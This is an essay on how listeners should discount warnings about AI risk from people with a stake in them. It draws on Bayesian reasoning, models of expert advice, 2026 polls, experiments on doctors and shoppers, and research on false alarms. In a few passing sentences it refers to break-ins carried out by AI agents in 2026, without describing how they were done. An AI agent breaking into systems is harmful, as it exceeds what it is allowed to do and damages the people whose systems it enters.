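If five consultants gave independent warnings, a listener could multiply the odds of danger by 1.5 five times, and the chance would rise from 10% to 46%. But if they all relied on the same report and sold the same protection, the first warning would raise the chance to 14% and the other four would add nothing. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the 2026 petition on slowing development. Their signatures count as fewer than 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, since many signers had seen the same results and talked to the same colleagues, but as more than one, because people in different companies and jobs also see different things.

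Speakers also react to each other. Krishna and Morgan studied two experts who know the same facts and speak in turn. When both are biased in the same direction, the listener does best to consult only the less biased one. In their example, the listener's average squared error is about 0.008 when consulting only an expert with a bias of 0.025. If advice from a second expert with a bias of 0.11 also influences the listener, the error rises to about 0.025 because the less biased expert becomes vaguer too.

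Consulting experts with opposite biases can help a great deal. Suppose one wants a hospital to use more AI than is wise, with a bias of 1/3, and the other wants it to use less, with a bias of 1/2. Neither would convey anything if consulted alone. But if the opponent speaks first and the supporter can then object, the hospital can learn the exact truth whenever θ is below 1/3. If the opponent understated what the program can do, the supporter would object and push the hospital to use far more AI than the truth justifies, so the opponent does better by being honest. If the supporter speaks first, the hospital learns nothing. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can reveal the whole truth.

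If both experts are so extreme that they always want the maximum or the minimum, however, the hospital learns nothing, whichever expert speaks first. Krishna and Morgan compare this to *Crossfire*, an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger, and call its debates "singularly uninformative". A debate about AI may be just as uninformative if it pairs someone certain of catastrophe with someone certain that AI is useless.

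These experts all have the same information, and the listener knows their biases. Krishna and Morgan accept that real advisers also have different information, which is a good reason to hear several even if they lean the same way. The listener is worse off if she doesn't know the biases. In Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, a listener consults one expert after another without knowing which are biased. The biased ones imitate honest experts so that she will stop asking, and having more experts available can leave her worse off.

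Listeners who avoid biased experts altogether also lose information, because those experts are often the best informed. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, examine a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful, and drop the informed one only if the bias grows further. A government that wants advice on AI faces a similar choice between its own officials and company engineers who have used unreleased models.

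### Evidence that listeners can check

A listener should discount a speaker's word when she profits from the claim, but the discount should shrink or disappear when she offers evidence that others can check. For example, once mathematicians had read the proof about Erdős's unit distance problem, OpenAI's motives no longer mattered in judging whether it was correct.

When evidence can be checked, even silence can be informative. Suppose every AI company knows its model's score on a safety test and can prove it. The company with the best score will publish. Buyers will then assume that any silent company did worse, so the next best will publish too, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a listener who understands the subject and the speakers' interests may be able to learn what she needs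 from them even if they don't compete. Competition is generally not enough for a listener who lacks that knowledge. A buyer who has never heard of the safety test, for example, will not notice that a company left out its score.

Most claims about AI fall somewhere between those a speaker can make up without penalty and those a listener can fully check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most earlier theory dealt with these two extremes. A company can publish a true score and leave out the tests it failed, as Meta did when it tried 27 versions of its model on LMArena and advertised one. In such cases, the speaker's motive is a clue to what may be missing. Khlaaf's question about Mythos's false-positive rate was a good use of suspicion, because Anthropic could answer it with a number.

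### When is it a fallacy to dismiss a claim by its motive?

Someone who rejects a claim by pointing to what the speaker gains from it is making what philosophers call an appeal to motive. In 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis named a related mistake "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes without argument that his opponent is wrong, then explains how she came to be so silly.

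Bayes's rule distinguishes fair appeals to a speaker's motive from fallacious ones. When a listener has only the speaker's word for a claim, the speaker's motive is relevant because it affects how likely she would be to make the claim if it were false. Her motive can justify ignoring her, but it cannot show that the claim is false, because true claims can also be profitable. Motive is irrelevant to an argument whose premises and steps the listener can check without trusting the speaker. Nearly everyone who speaks about AI has a possible motive, so the listener also needs some reason to think that this speaker's motive affected how likely she would be to make the claim if it were false.

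Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" was fair when applied to claims about Mythos that outsiders had to take on trust, since Anthropic gained from the publicity. It was fallacious when applied to AISI's test results, which did not depend on Anthropic's word. Altman's own interest as a competitor likewise makes his word weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about them.

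## How do audiences in fact discount claims about AI?

Few people use Bayes's rule to judge an AI executive's claims. In polls from September 2026, most Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies but still worried about the danger those people described. In experiments on doctors and shoppers, some people ignored a speaker's motive, while others suspected a motive that didn't exist.

### What Americans told pollsters

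The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Many reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

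Public First also asked about the AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half the respondents thought these leaders believed their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from 24 to 27 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none.

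In an earlier poll for the magazine The Argument, a much lower share, 27% of registered voters, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Subject of the question | Worried answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
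| Politico | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Much of the difference may come from the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say that she is very concerned, that the risk is moderate and that extinction is unlikely. But The Argument's poll came before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings were issued, so some of the difference may reflect a real change of opinion.

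Wording also affects how many people seem to want AI development to stop. When *Politico*'s poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, 47% chose it, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

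### Distrusting the messenger, believing the message

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have held both views. In *Politico*'s poll, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk and 26% called the warnings marketing. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that no one held both views.

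These views are compatible because trust can mean several things. A tenant may think her landlord is greedy and careless, and still believe him when he says the boiler might explode. The warning gives her another reason to distrust him, since he installed the boiler. Quinnipiac asked only how much trust people had in AI leaders, so a respondent who answered "none" may have doubted their honesty, their competence or their concern for other people. Only doubt about their honesty is a reason to discount what they say.

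People can also believe in the danger without relying on executives. Some will have read about the break-ins by AI agents. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If films were the main source of the fear, we could infer little from it about how people judge executives.

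In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both distrusted AI leaders and supported these standards, which is a sensible response to speakers who have a stake in what they claim.

However, poll respondents also lose nothing by overstating what they believe. A respondent can call extinction "almost certain", and nobody checks whether she has stopped saving for retirement. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. That 25% may have felt that they could do nothing about extinction, or may not have believed very firmly that it was likely. Either way, a politician who saw only the answers about extinction would overestimate how many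 votes depended on AI.

### Did the warnings change people's minds?

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. 19% chose the most worried answer and 27% chose the second most worried. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that year, at 42% and 45%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that worry had since risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

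Other polls found political gaps of different sizes. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. In it, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. By contrast, Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI.

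One possible cause of the gap is that conservatives heard a president they trusted dismiss the danger. Another is that liberals became more nervous about any powerful technology once Trump was in charge of regulating it. Trust in other messengers may matter too. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A professor's warning could therefore persuade more Democrats than Republicans.

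The polls cannot separate these causes or show how much the September warnings mattered, because the warnings came soon after the break-ins and every respondent could have heard about both. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the loudest warnings yet, the figure was 53%. The warnings may have changed people's fears for humanity without changing how they expected AI to affect their own lives.

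Interviewing the same people again can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who answers the survey or who calls themselves liberal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this in June and July, when 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also taken its survey in February and March. Repeat interviews cannot show why people changed their minds. For that, researchers have to randomly assign people to different messages, as Hoes and Gilardi did when they found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe.

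### Doctors reading trials that drug companies paid for

Medicine has good experiments on how people treat sources with a stake in their claims, because doctors regularly read studies paid for by companies that sell the drugs. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the NIH or gave no funder.

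The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one, and about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. Kesselheim said that doctors discounted company-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies", according to Medical Xpress (2012).

Multiplying the two effects gives a rigorous company-funded trial about one and a half times the odds of a moderately rigorous NIH-funded one, so these doctors did not dismiss good evidence because a company had funded it.

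The researchers nevertheless thought the doctors had been too sceptical. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a primary determinant of its credibility. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) takes the doctors' side. Some suspicion of even a rigorous trial is reasonable, because readers can't tell from a short summary whether the company left other trials unpublished.

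Real trials give a rough idea of how large the discount should be. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined trials of drugs made from living cells or organisms. The main result was positive in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the rest. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a fifth of the positive industry results (18 of every 85) would be due to the funding. The true share may be smaller, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Among trials that tested a drug against a placebo, and among those that tested it against another drug, the gaps were smaller and could be due to chance.

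In later experiments, some doctors hardly reacted to funding disclosures. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Those whose summary disclosed company funding rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised experiment with general practitioners, also found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect.

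The psychiatrists were later asked how far they agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, and they gave an average score of 8 out of 10. Yet they did not apply this belief to the summary they were given. One reason for the different results may be that Kesselheim's doctors knew the experiment was about funding, while the psychiatrists knew only that it concerned how they evaluated research. People who know that researchers are looking for suspicion may show more of it than they would in their ordinary work.

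Tijdink and colleagues also varied the trial's result. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug beat an established one and had few side effects, while the other half read that it worked no better and had serious side effects. The second group found its report more credible, at 5.10 against 4.29. The difference could reflect a sensible correction for journals' preference for positive results, or the successful drug may have sounded too good to be true.

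When a company funds a trial and reports that its own drug is no better than a rival's, the claim goes against the company's interest, so an ideal listener would give it extra weight. The psychiatrists did not, as funding made no more difference to their view of the bad result than to their view of the good one. If the public reads AI claims in the same way, an AI company that publishes an embarrassing test result will gain less credibility than it deserves.

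Doctors' reactions to drug studies are only a rough guide to how voters react to claims about AI. A more direct experiment would show people the same warning about an AI model and randomly attribute it to the company's chief executive, a rival, a university professor or a government tester. It should also vary the strength of the evidence, as Kesselheim's did. Otherwise it could show that people trust executives less, but not whether they ignore executives who have good evidence.

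### Noticing a sales pitch

People can discount a sales pitch only if they recognize it as one. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright coined the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how others try to influence them. For example, a customer trying on a jacket may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she remembers that he works on commission, and then like both him and the jacket less.

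In 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested when people become suspicious of a flattering sales assistant. People who played the customer, and so had other things to think about, were less suspicious than people who only watched. When the assistant's motive was obvious, both groups suspected him. An investor listening to a founder's presentation is in the customer's position, while a journalist writing about it the next day has more time to think about motives.

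Suspicion can also go too far. In 2007 Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke found that shoppers trusted a flattering sales assistant less even when the compliment came after they had paid, when the assistant had nothing left to gain. Some of the 26% who called AI warnings marketing may have made the same mistake, since they were judging AI leaders as a group and the leaders' incentives differ. But executives preparing to sell shares, unlike the assistant, still had a lot to gain.

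Telling listeners about a speaker's motive does not always protect them. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them a figure first. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
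|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, which the guesser did not know | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, which the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest subtracted about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, perhaps because they expected the discount or felt that the warning excused them. As a result, the guesses were higher than when the motive was secret. Kartik and colleagues' model predicts the same kind of inflation, but its informed listeners know exactly how much to subtract, unlike these guessers.

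So no single correction would work for every audience. The psychiatrists hardly discounted, the guessers discounted too little and the shoppers were suspicious without good reason. Kesselheim's doctors came closest to a sensible discount, but they should have discounted the most rigorous trials less.

### What officials did with the warnings

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

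Sacks was giving the rivals thesis official backing, and his post addressed the company's motive more than the danger. He also had interests of his own, because he was a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups usually prefer light regulation.

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that the feared disasters would not happen. He also argued that the United States had to beat China, as Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports. Only the first argument rejects the warning, since a president could think AI was very dangerous and still conclude that letting China get ahead would be worse.

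The public partly shared his concern about China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

On 29 September, after lunch with technology executives at the White House, Trump announced that the industry would police itself. The companies agreed to let third parties assess the safety of their models and to tighten their internal controls. Amodei got a voluntary version of the outside checks he had asked for, but no slowdown. It is hard to infer from this how much Trump believed the warnings, because he could have backed voluntary checks that would barely hinder his economic plans even if he thought the danger was imaginary.

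Some of his opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a thorough testing regime. Sacks treated distrust of the companies as a reason to ignore their warnings, but someone who doesn't trust a company to keep a promise also has a reason to want a law.

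### What investors did

Investors have a reason to discount claims about AI more carefully than voters do, because they lose money when they believe a false one. Studies by Li and by Wen and Guo suggest that investors do discount these claims, but late, since share prices rose after companies talked up their use of AI and fell months later.

Prices can also move sharply on a claim that investors have had weeks to consider. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in a paper that the final training run of its V3 model had used less than $6 million worth of computing. It released a stronger model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. The shares rose about 9% the next day. Outsiders could download and test DeepSeek's models but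 could not confirm what the company had spent.

Share prices are less useful for judging warnings of catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September 2026, so no market price reflected their investors' view of the warnings. Even a clear movement in another company's shares would be ambiguous, because a warning may persuade investors that AI is powerful, which would raise the price, or that strict regulation is coming, which would lower it. Shareholders also couldn't profit from a correct bet on human extinction.

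Interest rates offer a more indirect test. People who expect to die soon, or to become very rich, have less reason to save. If many investors came to expect either outcome from AI, long-term rates should rise, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks.

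Growing fear of extinction would have the opposite effect. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely, or to expect slower growth in consumption. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news also moves bond yields. The releases mostly showed what AI could do, so the result is not evidence of how bond investors would react to an insider's warning like Coxon's.

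## Do warnings that do not come true make people ignore later ones?

The false-alarm effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones did not come true, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The effect is hard to measure for warnings about AI because few of them have given a date. But psychologists have produced the effect in laboratories, and American forecasters issue enough tornado warnings for researchers to look for it in real disasters.

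### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in volunteers who were expecting an electric shock, and collected the experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the design described in the chapter *It's Now or Never*, three successive warnings led up to the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz found that false alarms affected both the volunteers' fear and their protective behaviour. However, his volunteers knew only what the experimenter told them, whereas someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky or turn on the television.

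LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people play a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Players saw a temperature forecast and a computer program's advice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for an experiment of this design with 354 students, who each played 60 nights, 18 of them with frost. Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. The chance of frost at which the program advised salting varied between groups.

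| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Players' average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.6 |

The program with the 20% threshold gave the best advice, although nearly two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. When a disaster would do far more harm than taking a precaution, most of a good system's warnings will be false alarms.

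Players trusted the program somewhat more when it gave fewer false alarms. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. When the threshold stayed at 20% and players were also shown the chance of frost, they followed the advice more closely, and the expected cost of their decisions fell from about $1,050 a night to $991. False-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the game cannot show how people would treat a system that was almost always wrong.

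### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more, after adjusting for differences such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice. People in those areas may have ignored more warnings, but the data did not record whether they did, so some other difference between the areas could be responsible.

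Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are more certain, but people then get less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that average notice fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, while the National Weather Service was focusing on reducing false alarms. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, which suggests that trading one for the other saves few lives.

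Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 Americans within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. When a county's actual false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, its residents' odds of having taken any protective action were about 18% lower. The number of false alarms people thought they had experienced made no significant difference.

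A larger study found almost the reverse. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having taken action. A perceived false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 8% higher odds of reporting action. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county had no clear effect.

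### Why actual and perceived false alarms differ

In both surveys, people's impressions bore little relation to the real figures. The residents Lim and colleagues surveyed estimated the ratio at 39% on average, when it was about 87%. The Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but does not tell the public afterwards which ones were false, so people have to judge for themselves.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of people described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, in some cases because the forecasters were lying. Another 7% thought of siren tests and faults. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that people also confuse false alarms with near misses. For instance, Victoria University of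 Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an extreme storm that produced a wave about 10 metres high, but whether the sea flooded a particular street depended on the tide and the shape of the coast. A resident whose street stayed dry could easily think the forecasters had been wrong.

The perceived ratio may therefore measure people's attitudes more than their experience. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. The odd result in the southeast could be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

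The actual false-alarm ratio could still affect people who don't know it. Someone who has sheltered in a cellar for nothing several times may become slower to do so again, even without keeping count. Counties with many false alarms may also have weaker storms, which give people less reason to shelter. In the southeast, about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

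Other evidence is equally mixed. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of students in Nebraska in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* reports that false alarms reduce preparation for floods and increase the damage, but this result comes from a computer model designed to simulate lost trust, so it cannot show that real people lose trust.

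False alarms may also make people hesitate. In Carnation, Washington, which lies below a dam, the siren that warns of a dam failure has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she said this was probably the wrong decision. Overall, false alarms probably make some people slower or less likely to act, but many people still take shelter even where three in four warnings are false.

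### When no harm follows

A warning is a false alarm in the strict sense if the danger never existed. But the harm may also not have happened because people prevented it, because it is still to come, or because the warning was only of a small chance of harm.

The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example of a warning that did not come true because people acted on it, though people still argue about whether it is one. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. Experts feared failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control, and organisations spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The programmers who did the repairs credit their work for this, and errors in some programs they missed show that the fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more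 than 150 of them a wrong estimate of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome.

Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which made much less effort and had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued that organisations could have waited and repaired most systems when they failed. The comparison between countries is the best evidence available, because it shows roughly what happened without the precaution. But it isn't a clean test, since those countries also used software that American companies had already corrected. Most likely, the danger was real but the most dramatic warnings exaggerated it. By late 1999 many governments were saying they expected no disaster, though some people remember only the earlier warnings.

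A warning can be right about a danger even if it gets the date wrong. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast with about 95% confidence that an earthquake of roughly magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993. The earthquake came in September 2004. In 1994 a resident would have had good reason to trust the agency's dates less, but not to think the fault was safe.

Warnings that give a low probability are the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a forecaster issues ten independent warnings and gives each a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that none does is

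0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

So even if her probabilities are exactly right, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of her ten warnings comes true and she looks as if she exaggerated. If she had given each warning a 50% chance, the probability of ten failures would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten failures would be strong evidence that she exaggerates.

Ten warnings that do not come true still count a little against the forecaster who gave each danger a 10% chance. That forecaster had about a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen, while a sceptic who put each danger at 1% had a 90% chance. The ten misses therefore multiply the odds that the sceptic is right, rather than the forecaster, by 0.90 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.6. Against the forecaster who said 50%, they multiply the odds by more than 900.

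Warnings about AI are rarely independent, because many rest on the same assumption, such as that more capable systems will be hard to control. If ten warnings each give a 10% chance of harm, and all must come true or fail together, there is a 90% chance that none comes true, so their failure is little evidence that the estimates were too high. Nobody would be left to record a correct warning of extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find only extinction warnings that failed, however large the risk was.

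### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, Kevin Roose, a columnist at the newspaper, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". In his view, people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

A warning has failed to come true only if it predicted harm that should have happened by now. The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement gave no date or probability for a catastrophe. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, which concerned fake news and spam, also gave no date or probability. Some other warnings were more specific.

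| Speaker and year | Warning | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Still warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than people is more likely than not, and safe only if people can control it | 2000 | Missed | No, he died in 2009 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | A war fought with nanotechnology | 2015 | Missed | Yes, about AI |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, or ten at most | 2024 | Missed or late | Yes |
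| Dario Amodei, 2023 | A "substantial risk" that AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks in two to three years | 2026 | Some of the ability exists, but no large attack has followed | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | A 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years | 2054 | Open | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | 2036 | Open | Yes |

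Musk posted his warning on the website Edge, adding that it was "not a case of crying wolf", and then deleted it. His deadline passed about 20 months before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Whether he was wrong only about the timing depends on whether the break-in counts as "seriously dangerous", a term he had not defined.

Amodei told the US Senate what AI might enable people to do, but did not predict that anyone would. Some of that ability now exists, as Anthropic told investors in its prospectus. The absence of an attack could mean that safeguards worked, that few people want to carry one out, or that the models help less than he feared.

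Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made his forecast, and has since disowned his writing from that period. Listeners can fairly remember the failed forecast when he makes another confident prediction, but it has no bearing on Hubinger's credibility, because Hubinger did not make it. Listeners who treat everyone worried about AI as a single source will blame each of them for the others' mistakes.

The critics have a stronger complaint about warnings with no deadline, because events can never prove them wrong. Yudkowsky now generally declines to say when he expects disaster. This may be honest, since he thinks AI could improve itself suddenly at almost any time, but it means listeners cannot check his judgement before it is too late.

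Proposals for strict rules can also sound like failed predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed outside audits and tight security for a class of models starting at 10²³ computing operations in training. Meta had already released a model above that level for public download, and no catastrophe followed. A rule can be a sensible precaution against an unlikely disaster, just as salting was on nights with a 20% chance of frost, but a threshold that harmless models have already passed makes later proposals easier to dismiss.

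Polls show little sign that the public has grown tired of the warnings. YouGov found no real fall in fear of AI after 2023 among either liberals or conservatives, and fatigue should have caused one. However, the break-ins of 2026 gave people new reasons to worry, which could have hidden some fatigue.

### The fear of seeming alarmist

Experts who are afraid of crying wolf may understate a danger instead. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so a dramatic finding can look unprofessional even when it is well supported. Brysse and her colleagues thought opponents' accusations of alarmism had added to the pressure to be restrained.

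Sea level was one of their main examples. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published projections that implied a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year over the following period, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out the possibility that ice would flow into the sea faster in future, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel said so openly, but many readers would have remembered only the range. In 2013 the panel raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres.

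Some projections were too low, but these figures don't show that fear was the reason. A scientist who leaves out a process she cannot model may be following the rules of her field. Climate scientists also did not understate everything. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. After allowing for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences, they found that 14 were consistent with the warming that followed.

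Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers understate their fears in this way. If they do, listeners who expect hype will make the error worse. A researcher who privately puts the chance of a disaster at 10% might say 5% in public to avoid ridicule. If a listener assumes that everyone in AI exaggerates and halves the figure, she will end up at 2.5%.

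## How can people who warn about AI stay credible?

A researcher who puts the risk at 5% when she believes it is 10% may avoid ridicule, but she gives listeners no better reason to trust her. To earn their trust, she has to show that she would have said something different if the danger had been smaller. She can do this in several ways, although most of the evidence for them comes from other fields, such as pollution and climate change.

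### Dates, probabilities and published scores

Unlike a warning with no deadline, a forecast with a date and a probability can fail, and listeners can score it. A common measure, the Brier score, is

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Low scores are better, so a person who exaggerates every danger builds up a bad average. Her record also helps listeners estimate how often she raises false alarms.

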